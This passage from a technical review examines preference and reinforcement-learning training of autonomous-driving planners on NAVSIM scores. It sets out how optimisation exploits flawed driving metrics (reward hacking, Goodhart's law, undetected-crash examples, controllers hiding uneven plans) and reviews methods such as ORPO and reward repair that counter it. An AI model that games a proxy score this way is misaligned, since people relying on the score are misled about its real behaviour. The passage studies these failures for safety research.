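With other settings fixed, adding the targets raised PDMS from 93.78 to 94.42. The best of the 64 proposals then averaged 99.78, so the planner nearly always had an excellent path available and lost more than five points on average by choosing another. Training on comparisons between proposals did not clearly help. When Rao and colleagues added a loss that penalized ranking pairs of proposals in the wrong order, PDMS fell by 0.34 points with real training scenes and rose by 0.26 when they included synthetic ones. They trained each version once, so both changes could be noise.

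The final planner scored 95.1 when trained on NAVSIM's own scenes and 95.6 with the synthetic ones added. Because every alternative is a bent version of the recorded path, the method is unlikely to find a completely different manoeuvre.

### A separate reward for each check

A single score doesn't show why a plan did badly, as with the two plans that scored 0.583. *HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a separate reward for each check. The planner picks two promising paths and makes 25 variants of each by stretching and rotating it. For each check, the program subtracts the group's average from a variant's result and divides the difference by the group's spread. These relative results train a separate set of probabilities for that check, so a plan can earn credit for progress and still lose credit for following too closely.

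They compared this with single rewards, using EPDMS as the measure.

| Reward | NC | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | 92.0 | 41.3 | 3.9 | 62.6 |
| PDMS | 97.9 | 98.2 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Distance and PDMS | 97.9 | 98.3 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
| Separate reward for each check | 98.2 | 98.3 | 86.2 | 88.6 |

Distance alone was a very poor reward, mainly because it made the driving much less comfortable. A path can pass close to every recorded position and still accelerate and brake sharply in between, which this reward does not discourage. Distance did less harm when Yao and colleagues used it only to train the planner's ordinary predictions, without reinforcement learning. EPDMS was then 86.7.

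Separating the rewards gained 0.8 points over PDMS. This is compatible with Shang and colleagues' finding that one combined target beat separate predictions for each score, by 88.8 to 87.3. Their separate predictions estimated each path's scores independently and didn't directly train the probabilities that decide between paths, as HAD's separate rewards do.

To avoid simulating every variant during training, HAD looks up the scores of the most similar path among 8,192 that a simulator has already scored. This cut training from 64.4 hours to 13.6. The shortcut relies on similar paths having similar scores, which is most likely to be wrong for near misses.

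HAD's lead over other planners is harder to judge than the comparison between rewards. In the paper's results, a planner called DiffRefiner equals or beats HAD on all nine checks, yet its EPDMS is 2.4 points lower. The most likely explanation is that the totals come from different versions of the scoring program. *DriveFuture* (2026) mentions a corrected official version that applies the human filter consistently.

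### Rules without human demonstrations

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, removed the human path from training. Their planner, ZTRS, chooses from 16,384 fixed paths, and a program computes EPDMS for all of them in every training scene. They leave out the filter that disregards violations the human driver also committed, since it depends on the recorded drive. Because every path has a score, training can adjust the probabilities of all the paths at once instead of relying on a small sample that may contain no good ones.

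ZTRS still depends on people indirectly. Its list of paths comes from clustering recorded human driving, so every option resembles a path that a person once drove.

The choice of rules strongly affected the results. With only the safety checks as a reward, EPDMS was 72.0 and progress was 63.3, because nothing rewarded the car for moving. Adding progress raised EPDMS to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. The comfort reward includes an extra penalty for plans that conflict with the previous one. Without that penalty, extended comfort fell from 77.2 to 53.8.

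Training the model to copy the single highest-scoring path in each scene worked badly, with an EPDMS of 76.7. Li and colleagues explain that many paths can score highly, so the model can't learn a pattern from the single best one.

On ordinary scenes, a version trained to imitate the human path scored slightly higher than ZTRS, 86.2 to 85.3. On NAVSIM's harder test set, which adds synthetic follow-up scenes, ZTRS scored 45.5, while GTRS-Dense, a similar planner trained with human demonstrations, scored 41.7. Rules may therefore help most in situations that are rare in the logs, although the two planners also differ in other ways.

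DriveDPO, HAD and ZTRS thus give three different answers about the value of the human path.

| Planner and measure | Human path | Rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO, PDMS | 82.5 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| HAD, EPDMS | 62.6 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| ZTRS, EPDMS | 86.2 | 85.3 | – |

Much of the disagreement comes from what else each planner learns. HAD already relies heavily on distance from the human path in its final choice, so including distance in the reward adds little information. ZTRS combines its learned probabilities with separate predictions of the rule scores. Its imitation version presumably does the same, which would explain why that version rarely leaves the road. DriveDPO offers the cleanest comparison because its imitation-only version had no access to the rules and its rules-only version had no access to the human path. The rules contributed more in that comparison, but including the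 human path still prevented collisions that training on the rules alone did not.

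## How optimisation exploits a hand-written preference score

A score can agree almost perfectly with good driving on the futures a model ordinarily produces, yet training the model to favour the highest scores can still make its driving worse. Suppose a score rewards progress and detects collisions from the distance between vehicle centres, so it misses some rear-end collisions. The table gives made-up values for a model before preference training.

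| What the car does | How often | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| Hesitates | 15% | 5 | 5 |
| Crashes, and the program detects it | 4.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs into the car ahead, and the program misses it | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

Over this model's driving, the score and the true value correlate at 0.99, because they differ in only one case in a thousand. Someone who checked 500 of the model's futures by hand would have a 61% chance of finding no disagreement.

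The error matters more as selection gets stronger. A program that chooses the highest-scoring of 6 independent candidates picks an undetected crash in 0.6% of scenes. This rises to 6% with 64 candidates and 64% with 1,024, the number DriveDPO draws. If training continued until the model always produced the top-scoring behaviour, its average score would rise from 7.16 to 10, while its average true value would fall from 7.15 to 0.

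Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues that fits this case. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy here is the driving model before training. A proxy reward is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have correlation r over the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

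The harm from over-optimising a score depends on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal determine which form applies, and that long tails make the strong form more likely. An undetected crash with an excellent score is a rare but very large discrepancy, so driving scores are at risk of the strong form.

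### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as quality. If a score is the sum of true quality and equally variable random noise, both normally distributed, a candidate that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points above average in true quality. Distance from a single recording contains this kind of noise, since a candidate can score well just by guessing correctly which driver would go first. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. The effect makes the gain smaller than it looks but doesn't reverse it, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for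 it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches situations where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. At ordinary speeds, a slower car is usually less likely to crash, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in great danger. The formula may also be a simplification that fits only the cases its designers examined. For example, the distance between two cars' centres works for cars side by side but not nose to tail. *Embedded Agency* says that typical outputs avoid this problem, but that optimising too hard leads away from them.

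In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. Gentle braking may correlate with safe driving in the logs because attentive drivers notice hazards early. Training a planner to brake gently doesn't make it detect hazards earlier, and it may brake gently even when a child runs into the road. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

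Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the score's designers. For example, a team that wants to top a public leaderboard can tune its planner to quirks of the scoring program, even if the benchmark's organisers wanted safer planners. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. For now, people cause this problem, because a trajectory model has no such goals.

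### Minimising the preference cost directly

Azevedo and colleagues use a differentiable preference cost, so training can lower it by moving the predicted positions, without ranking the predictions. They tried this in a second training stage with the cost as the only objective. The predictions became unrealistic, with trajectories collapsing onto the road users, whereas ranking with the same cost kept the trajectories' shapes realistic. They report the failure in one sentence without figures, but the cost formula suggests some explanations.

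One weakness of the score is that its distance term checks only the last position. Suppose a car travelled 60 metres in six seconds. A prediction could leave the car at its starting point until the last time step and then move it 60 metres at once. The final error would be zero, and the collision term would usually be zero too, because cars rarely start within the collision radius of one another. The prediction would then score the same as the recorded future.

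The large weight on collisions is another possible cause. In the earlier worked ranking, coming 10 centimetres inside the collision radius for one step added 50 to the cost. A prediction in which every car stays still and ends 40 metres short of the record has a cost of only 40. Direct minimisation with λ = 0 would help distinguish the two explanations, but Azevedo and colleagues report results for λ = 0 only with ranking.

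Gradients alone probably don't cause the problem. MotionDiffuser follows the gradient of the same collision term with little loss of accuracy, while its generator keeps the trajectories close to realistic ones. The lane-change predictor described earlier similarly trains with a collision penalty alongside its ordinary objectives. Minimising the cost directly, as the sole objective, leaves nothing to keep the trajectories realistic. Azevedo and colleagues decided against adding the cost to ordinary training because training objectives differ from model to model, and they report no test of that option.

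Ranking avoids the problem because the program only compares futures that the model already produces, and a pre-trained predictor rarely produces one in which a car moves 60 metres in a tenth of a second. Ranking also ignores the size of the cost, so a weight of 1,000 doesn't cause a correspondingly large change to the model. However, the same ranking without a margin more than tripled QCNet's collision rate.

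Tian and Goel also rank simulations instead of minimising their transport distance directly, but for practical reasons. Their simulator learns one movement at a time from recorded histories, which doesn't suit a score for a whole simulation, and they would have had to solve the transport problem at every training step. Their choice is therefore not evidence that direct training would have failed.

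### Drift with too few comparisons

Tian and Goel studied over-optimisation by varying the number of comparisons. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the simulator had moved from its reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. If a trained model gives each of its own outputs twice the probability that the reference model does, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69.

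With 0.5 comparisons per training scene, the simulator drifted from the reference and became less realistic than before preference training. With more comparisons, the same amount of drift produced better results. Further drift eventually reduced realism again.

Tian and Goel attribute the failure to Goodhart's law, arguing that the model over-optimises the incomplete signal from a small set of comparisons. Ordinary overfitting could produce the same result. They trained for 200,000 steps in all experiments, so with 0.5 comparisons per scene the model would have seen each comparison about 32 times as often as with the usual 16 per scene. It may have memorised particular simulations without learning what made some better than others.

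The transport distance on new scenes would help distinguish these explanations, but Tian and Goel plot only realism against drift. If the distance kept improving while realism fell, the model would be exploiting the measure. If both got worse, it would more likely have failed to generalise.

More data fixes overfitting but can't correct an error that every comparison shares. The transport distance doesn't include traffic lights, for example, so eight million comparisons would be as uninformative about them as 250,000.

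### Cars that avoid collisions by barely moving

If a reward penalises only collisions, a stationary car usually gets the best possible score. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards by training a car from scratch in the CARLA simulator. Its system combines progress and safety terms with a reward from a vision-language model. Two baselines use the same collision-only penalty but different reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and PPO.

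| Reward | Average speed | Distance per run | Routes completed | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only (SAC) | 0.37 km/h | 4.7 m | 1% | 0% |
| Collision penalty only (PPO) | 0.43 km/h | 14.8 m | 1% | 0% |
| Collisions, speed, lane keeping and smooth steering, added together | 21.4 km/h | 664 m | 29% | 8% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 km/h | 2,083 m | 98% | 97% |

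A run ended if the car stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but a reward based only on collisions does not penalise this. Adding a reward for speed got the car moving, though it then rarely reached its goal without a collision.

ASAP-RL was also nearly stationary in the comparison, but it probably failed to learn within the million training steps rather than exploiting its reward. That reward includes progress and overtaking, yet the car averaged only 1.25 km/h and also completed 1% of routes. Wasif and colleagues describe it as driving aggressively, which is hard to reconcile with that speed. The collision-only cars may also have failed to learn, but their reward gave them no incentive to move.

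Incomplete rewards did less damage in the earlier tests of ZTRS and of Tian and Goel's simulator, where the options already resembled human driving.

### Checking a reward before training

Developers can find some of these faults before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to published research on reinforcement learning for driving and reported flaws in nearly all of it.

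One way to check a reward is to compare its ranking of a few drives with the ranking people would choose. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 500 for a crash. On a 2-kilometre trip, a car that arrives gets 2,000 points, a car that stays parked gets 0, and a car that crashes halfway gets 500. Most people would rather the car stayed parked than crashed, so the reward fails the check. Raising the crash penalty to 10,000 gives the crash −9,000 points and corrects the order.

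A correct ranking can still imply an unacceptable level of risk. Another check is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. In this example, the reward is the number of metres driven minus 10,000 for each crash. A car that crashes once every 10 kilometres therefore scores zero, the same as a parked car, and any car that crashes less often scores higher.

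To rule out driving that crashes more than once every 500,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 500 million points. A car that is still learning crashes far more often than that, so for most of its training it would score best by staying parked. With a small penalty, the car can score well while crashing often, but a very large one recreates the problem of the collision-only reward.

The same calculation applies to PDMS, where a stationary plan can score 0.583 and a crash scores 0. A planner that drives perfectly in 58.3% of scenes and crashes in the rest would therefore have the same average as one that never moves. More realistically, raising progress from 87.5%, the human average, to 100% adds 0.052 to the score, which would offset crashes in about 5% of four-second scenes. Multiplying by the collision check prevents a plan's other subscores from offsetting a crash in the same scene,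 but averaging over many scenes lets higher scores elsewhere offset it.

Testing a reward on two or three drives can miss a fault that appears in others. Liu and colleagues mention a more systematic measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's. It would probably still miss the undetected crash in the first table unless the compared trajectories included a crash like it.

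### Staying close to the reference model

Ranking has the same weakness. It protects against absurd futures that the model never generates, but the model occasionally generates the undetected crash, and the program would rank it first.

A penalty for departing from the reference policy can help here. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises:

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

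Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. The χ² term measures the change in behaviour. Computing it for the first table means squaring each behaviour's new frequency, dividing by its old frequency, adding up the results and subtracting 1. Always driving normally gives a χ² of only 0.25, because the model already did so 80% of the time, while always running into the car ahead gives 999.

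Liu and colleagues go further and optimise for the worst case among all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their formula gives a guaranteed minimum for the improvement over the reference policy. The table shows the results of both methods for the example, with improvements measured in standard deviations of the true value.

| New policy | Average score | ORPO objective | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
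|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives normally | 8 | 7.84 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Always crashes undetected | 10 | 0.08 | −3.65 | −3.65 |

Both methods rank normal driving first, but the ORPO penalty doesn't completely remove the incentive to crash. A policy that drives normally 99.5% of the time and crashes undetected in the other 0.5% scores 7.85, slightly more than normal driving alone, although it has five times as many undetected crashes as the original model.

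The main difficulty is that r depends on the true reward, which nobody can measure directly. A developer who checked 500 futures and happened to find no undetected crash would estimate r as 1. The penalty would then be zero, and nothing would discourage the crash. Liu and colleagues train with several values of r and keep the one with the best worst-case result, but acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it.

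They tested their method on five tasks, including traffic control with a proxy reward based on speed, acceleration and following distance. The true reward used commuting time instead of speed. Their method had better worst-case results than ORPO, as expected since it optimises for the worst case, and remained competitive on the true reward. They also excluded drives that reached situations the reference policy never visited, and reported the frequency of those drives separately. Reward hacking is hardest to rule out in those situations.

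One version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its worst-case weights show which features a policy neglects or exploits, so developers know which part of the score to fix. This version did less well when the true reward depended on features it hadn't seen during training.

Keeping the simulator close to the reference model also preserves that model's faults and doesn't guarantee improvement. Tian and Goel's loss compares the simulator with a frozen reference model, but the simulator still drifted far enough to become less realistic.

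### Repairing a score with preferences

Human comparisons of trajectories can correct a hand-written score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, collects human preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, uses them to update the correction, and repeats.

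The comparisons focus on behaviour that appears only after optimisation. In the first table, a person would have to inspect about a thousand ordinary futures to find one undetected crash. After training on the score, nearly every future would contain such a crash, and the first comparison with the reference model would probably reveal the problem.

PBRR also limits what the correction can change. When the original reward orders a pair correctly, the training objective discourages changing either trajectory's reward. When the order is wrong, the objective discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the other trajectory's reward. The method relaxes both restrictions over time in case the original reward has other kinds of error.

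Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks, including a motorway on which a program controls some of the cars. The hand-written reward was average speed, and the controlled cars learned to block the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't merge. With PBRR, the controlled cars did better than the reference policy, but the method was no more efficient there than learning a reward entirely from preferences. On the other three tasks, it outperformed every alternative at some stage of training, including methods that kept the policy close to a weak reference.

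These results don't yet show that a few human judgements can repair a driving score. The researchers generated the preferences from the known true reward, because collecting enough expert judgements would have cost too much. Real raters may miss a brief collision among dozens of vehicles. A small repair could still be manageable. If each comparison took the 42 seconds that Tian and Goel's raters needed for scenes with 80 road users, 500 comparisons would take about six hours.

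A repaired reward may also stop working with further training. On an insulin treatment task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so developers would need to keep checking the model's behaviour and collecting new comparisons throughout training.

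## What planners lost while their driving scores rose

Several planners have two public versions, one that imitates human driving and a later one that its developers optimised for a driving score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared such versions to find out what else changed when the score rose. They tested seven pairs on NAVSIM and one on nuPlan, an older planning benchmark, without retraining any of the planners.

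None of these planners learned from preference pairs. Most learned by reinforcement learning, with PDMS or a close variant as the reward, and one searches for a high-scoring path while driving. The findings about PDMS still apply to any ranking built from it, because a program can't use a score to rank two plans that score the same. The findings about training are less certain to apply. The training of one planner, ReCogDrive, resembles preference training because it generates a group of plans for each scene and favours those that score above the group's average. But ReCogDrive can output any path, including a wobbly one, whereas DriveDPO chooses from a fixed list of human-like paths.

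### From a planned path to a score

Zhu and colleagues divide scoring into four steps. A difference between two plans can disappear at any of them.

| Step | What the program does | How a difference can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Simulates a controller steering the car along the plan | The controller smooths out a wobble |
| Measurement | Computes quantities such as acceleration from the simulated drive | No quantity describes the difference |
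| Subscore | Converts each quantity to a number between 0 and 1 | Both plans are within the limit, so both get 1 |
| Total | Combines the subscores | The subscore has no weight |

Suppose a plan calls for a peak acceleration of 2.8 m/s². The simulated car reaches only 1.2 m/s², which is below the comfort limit of 2.4 m/s², so the plan gets full marks for comfort. A gentler plan that calls for 0.9 m/s² gets the same marks.

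For the last two steps, the effect of a small change in some behaviour D is a product of two factors, where c is the subscore that depends on D:

∂PDMS/∂D = ∂PDMS/∂c × dc/dD

The first factor is zero if the total leaves out the subscore, and the second is zero as long as D stays within its limit. If either is zero, the score doesn't change.

### Driving on the wrong side of the road

NAVSIM's software checks whether a car drives against the direction of traffic, but PDMS gives this check a weight of zero. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept pairs in which both paths passed the collision and road checks, made nearly equal progress, and had identical comfort and time-to-collision results.

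This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way paths travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic direction on average, yet the mean difference in PDMS was about 0.00002 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the formula didn't use the available direction check. When the researchers recalculated the totals with that check as a multiplier, as in EPDMS, the wrong-way paths scored 0.797 lower on average.

These pairs show that PDMS permits wrong-way driving, but they don't show that planners learn to do it. A planner that strays into the opposite lane will sometimes meet a car there and lose points.

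### Comfort limits and tied plans

The comfort check has a weight in the score but almost never affects the result. It failed in 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). One of its six tests can't fail, because the simulated vehicle's lateral acceleration is always zero. Comfort therefore adds about 0.167 to the score of nearly every plan that passes the safety checks.

Many different plans also tie for the highest score. DiffusionDrive v2, a planner that generates paths by gradually removing noise, produced 800 candidates for each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of them, multiple candidates tied for the highest PDMS, about 147 on average. Heading jitter among the tied candidates ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians.

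Heading jitter measures how unevenly a path turns. A NAVSIM plan has eight half-second segments. The path turns by some angle between each segment and the next, and jitter adds up the sizes of the changes in that angle. A straight line or a steady curve has a jitter of zero. A path whose segments point alternately 4 degrees to the left and 4 degrees to the right has a jitter of about 1.7 radians.

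Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort check with a continuous one has limited effect, because the score still measures the simulated drive, in which the controller has already removed much of the jitter. When Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions, DiffusionDrive v2 kept 65 to 98% of its lead over the smoother v1.

Reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of the planner Plan-R1 on nuPlan from 0.855 to 0.889 with replayed traffic. The planner's average peak forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, but the comfort result hardly changed. The increase in jerk is small compared with NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³ for the same quantity.

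### How the controller hides uneven plans

To test the execution step, Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans by averaging each point with its two neighbours, leaving the first and last points fixed. This removed 70% of the jitter on one set of scenes and 74% on another. PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007, which is indistinguishable from no change.

In a similar test on Qwen-Drive, a planner based on a vision-language model, evening out the speeds along the same paths nearly halved the sharpest change in speed, from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and lowered PDMS by 0.0002.

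This insensitivity is harmless if a real car's controller also removes the wobbles, because passengers never feel them. It becomes a problem if the planner is later paired with a controller that follows its plans more closely.

### Before and after optimisation

The table shows average results on NAVSIM's standard test set. Lane keeping and direction are better when higher, and jitter is better when lower.

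| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Direction | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
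| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| DrivoR, with TOAD search | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Lane keeping and direction got worse for every planner except NoRD, though Qwen-Drive's change in direction is within the margin of error. Jitter more than doubled for both sizes of ReCogDrive and for DiffusionDrive. (DiffusionDrive v2 is a new release of the planner, so reinforcement learning may not explain all its changes.)

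The higher scores reflected some real improvement. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, traced ReCogDrive's gain mainly to leaving the road less often and making more progress. Between 52 and 57% of the gain came from scenes where the imitation version had failed a safety check outright and the optimised version passed. *ReCogDrive* (2025), which introduced the planner, describes its gain from reinforcement learning as safer driving. That is fair for road departures in this test, but the paper's PDMS results could not have shown the losses in direction and lane keeping.

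The fall in lane keeping should also be read with some caution, because the check fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, and *DriveCritic* (2025) points out that human drivers often do this for good reason, such as to give something more room. Even so, Fu and colleagues found that ReCogDrive-2B's lane keeping fell from 97.1% to 90.9% under the official EPDMS scoring, which disregards violations that the human driver also committed.

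NoRD shows that training on PDMS doesn't have to make these things worse. It had the same kind of reward as ReCogDrive, yet it improved on PDMS, lane keeping, direction and jitter. It may have had more room to improve. According to *NoRD* (2026), its developers deliberately limited the data for the imitation stage and relied on reinforcement learning for more of the training. Even after reinforcement learning, its PDMS was below the starting level of all the others, and its direction result was still the lowest of the seven optimised planners. It could also have improved because it builds its plans from a fixed set of recorded human movements, which limits how uneven the plans can be.

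NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slower and 0.66 metres shorter on average. PDMS gives a plan no credit for progress if it fails a safety check, and the share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among plans that passed, progress stayed the same.

### Searching for a high score while driving

A planner can also optimise a score without further training. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes TOAD, which starts from a planner's chosen path and tries 64 variations of its acceleration and steering. A neural network predicts the score of each, because the true PDMS depends on what other cars do next. TOAD keeps the best eight, generates 64 new variations around them, and typically repeats this five times.

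The method raised PDMS for all seven planners that Xu and colleagues tested. On NAVSIM's harder test, it raised the iPad planner's EPDMS from 0.347 to 0.498. It also improved DrivoR's driving score on three of four datasets in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

But the search works only with a network that can score unfamiliar paths accurately. When Xu and colleagues used one trained only to score a fixed list of paths, DrivoR's EPDMS fell from 0.546 to 0.247. The search found paths that the network wrongly rated highly, an example of extremal Goodhart. Stopping early when confidence dropped, and requiring DrivoR's own scorer to agree with each change, raised EPDMS to 0.542. Even with the better network, searching for too many rounds lowered EPDMS.

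TOAD limits such errors by penalizing discomfort and large departures from the original path. Zhu and colleagues compared the path TOAD selects with the path that has the highest predicted PDMS. After one round, the path with the highest prediction gained 0.008 in actual PDMS, but its direction score fell from 0.94 to 0.91. After ten rounds, its direction score was still 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the path TOAD selects. The direction score improved slightly in a different version of TOAD whose target includes direction.

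Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveTTO* that, across six planners, a larger pool of candidates contained better paths but led a single scoring network to choose worse ones. Their method replaces a path only if two networks both predict an improvement. It reduced the share of plans with a PDMS of zero from 1.63% to 1.13%.

### Gains that reverse under a different controller

NAVSIM scores one plan at a time, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the planners in closed loop. They used WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves. Each of the 288 scenes lasted four seconds, and the planner made a new plan every half second while the other cars followed their recorded paths. The scenes were difficult cases in which an earlier planner had failed.

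The researchers ran every scene in two ways. With tracking, a simulated controller followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. With playback, WorldEngine's default, the simulator moved the car to where the plan put it half a second later and set its speed from the plan's next tenth of a second. Each planner's first plan was the same in both.

| Planner | PDMS with tracking | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
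|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| DrivoR, with TOAD search | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

(The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.) Reinforcement learning helped ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive with tracking but seriously harmed them with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

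An uneven plan can disrupt a car's speed more under playback than under a controller. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its plan, like ReCogDrive's, has points half a second apart. A smooth plan would put the first two points 5 and 10 metres ahead, while an uneven one might put them at 5.3 and 9.7 metres. A controller would mostly even this out, but playback would set the car's speed to (9.7 − 5.3) / 0.5, or 8.8 metres per second, and the next plan would start from that speed. Some plans are so uneven that the second point lies behind the first. In earlier playback runs, this happened in 18% of ReCogDrive-2B's plans before reinforcement learning and 36% after.

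Qwen-Drive had a different problem. In its earlier playback runs, 83% of the optimised planner's plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But new plans started an average of 2.2 metres per second faster than the previous plan had specified, so the slowdown kept being postponed. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. With tracking, new plans started only 0.6 metres per second faster on average.

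The reversal seems to require repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues had the optimised Qwen-Drive follow its first plan for the full four seconds, switching from tracking to playback changed PDMS by only 0.005.

### Which result is closer to real driving?

Playback assumes that a car moves exactly to the points in its plan, which no real car does, so the losses under playback don't show that these planners would leave real roads more often. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a little evidence to the contrary. In its tests of ReCogDrive on a full-size vehicle, further open-loop training raised the number of runs without a safety driver's intervention from one of five to four of five. However, five runs are very few, and the training was not the same.

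However, the gains with tracking may overstate how much the planners improved. The test used the same type of controller and vehicle model as NAVSIM's scoring program, so the planners may have learned to suit that controller in particular. The imitation versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did worse with tracking than with playback, so they had room to improve in this way. A third controller, unlike either tracking or playback, would be a more informative test.

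Zhu and colleagues don't identify what causes the reversal. The simulated car followed Qwen-Drive's plans more closely after reinforcement learning than before, so the cause can't simply be that optimised plans are harder to follow. The researchers suggest that NoRD's fixed set of movements and TOAD's penalties may have protected those planners, but testing this would require versions without these restrictions. They studied only one released version of each planner, so they can't say how much the results would vary if developers repeated the training.

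The main comparison used only replayed traffic. In the earlier playback runs, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive also did worse by 0.18 to 0.36 after optimisation when the other cars reacted, while NoRD and TOAD still improved.

### Consequences for preference pairs

DriveDPO should be less prone to uneven plans than ReCogDrive because its list of paths comes from human driving. Its first training stage also indirectly discourages wrong-way paths. If the human stayed in the correct lane, a path 3.5 metres to the side at every point has a distance of 9.9 from the human's path. It gets 37% as much target probability as a path with the same PDMS that matches the human's exactly.

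The preference stage adds no such protection. It rejects only paths with a PDMS below 0.3, so it would never reject a wrong-way path that scores well. It also would not reject a path for leading to an abrupt change of speed in the next plan, because each pair covers a single moment.

Small differences between plans can also change PDMS a lot. Fu and colleagues generated six plans per scene with their own planner. In 143 of 12,146 scenes, the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other but differed by at least 0.5 in PDMS. In an example from *DriveTTO*, moving the requested endpoint by 5 centimetres changed PDMS from 1 to 0. DriveDPO's near-miss rule selects unsafe paths that resemble the human's, so some of its pairs may depend on differences too small for the planner to detect with its sensors.

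The ranking loss that Rao and colleagues added to their planner ignores pairs whose PDMS differs by 0.005 or less, so it doesn't rank tied plans arbitrarily. But it gives the most weight to pairs with the largest differences in score, including those where a difference of a few centimetres changes a high score to zero.

### Whether a broader score fixes the problem

EPDMS fixes the clearest omission by including driving direction as a multiplier. It does little about ties, since several DiffusionDrive v2 candidates still shared the top score in 269 of the 450 difficult scenes. It also still scores the simulated drive, so the controller can hide an uneven plan.

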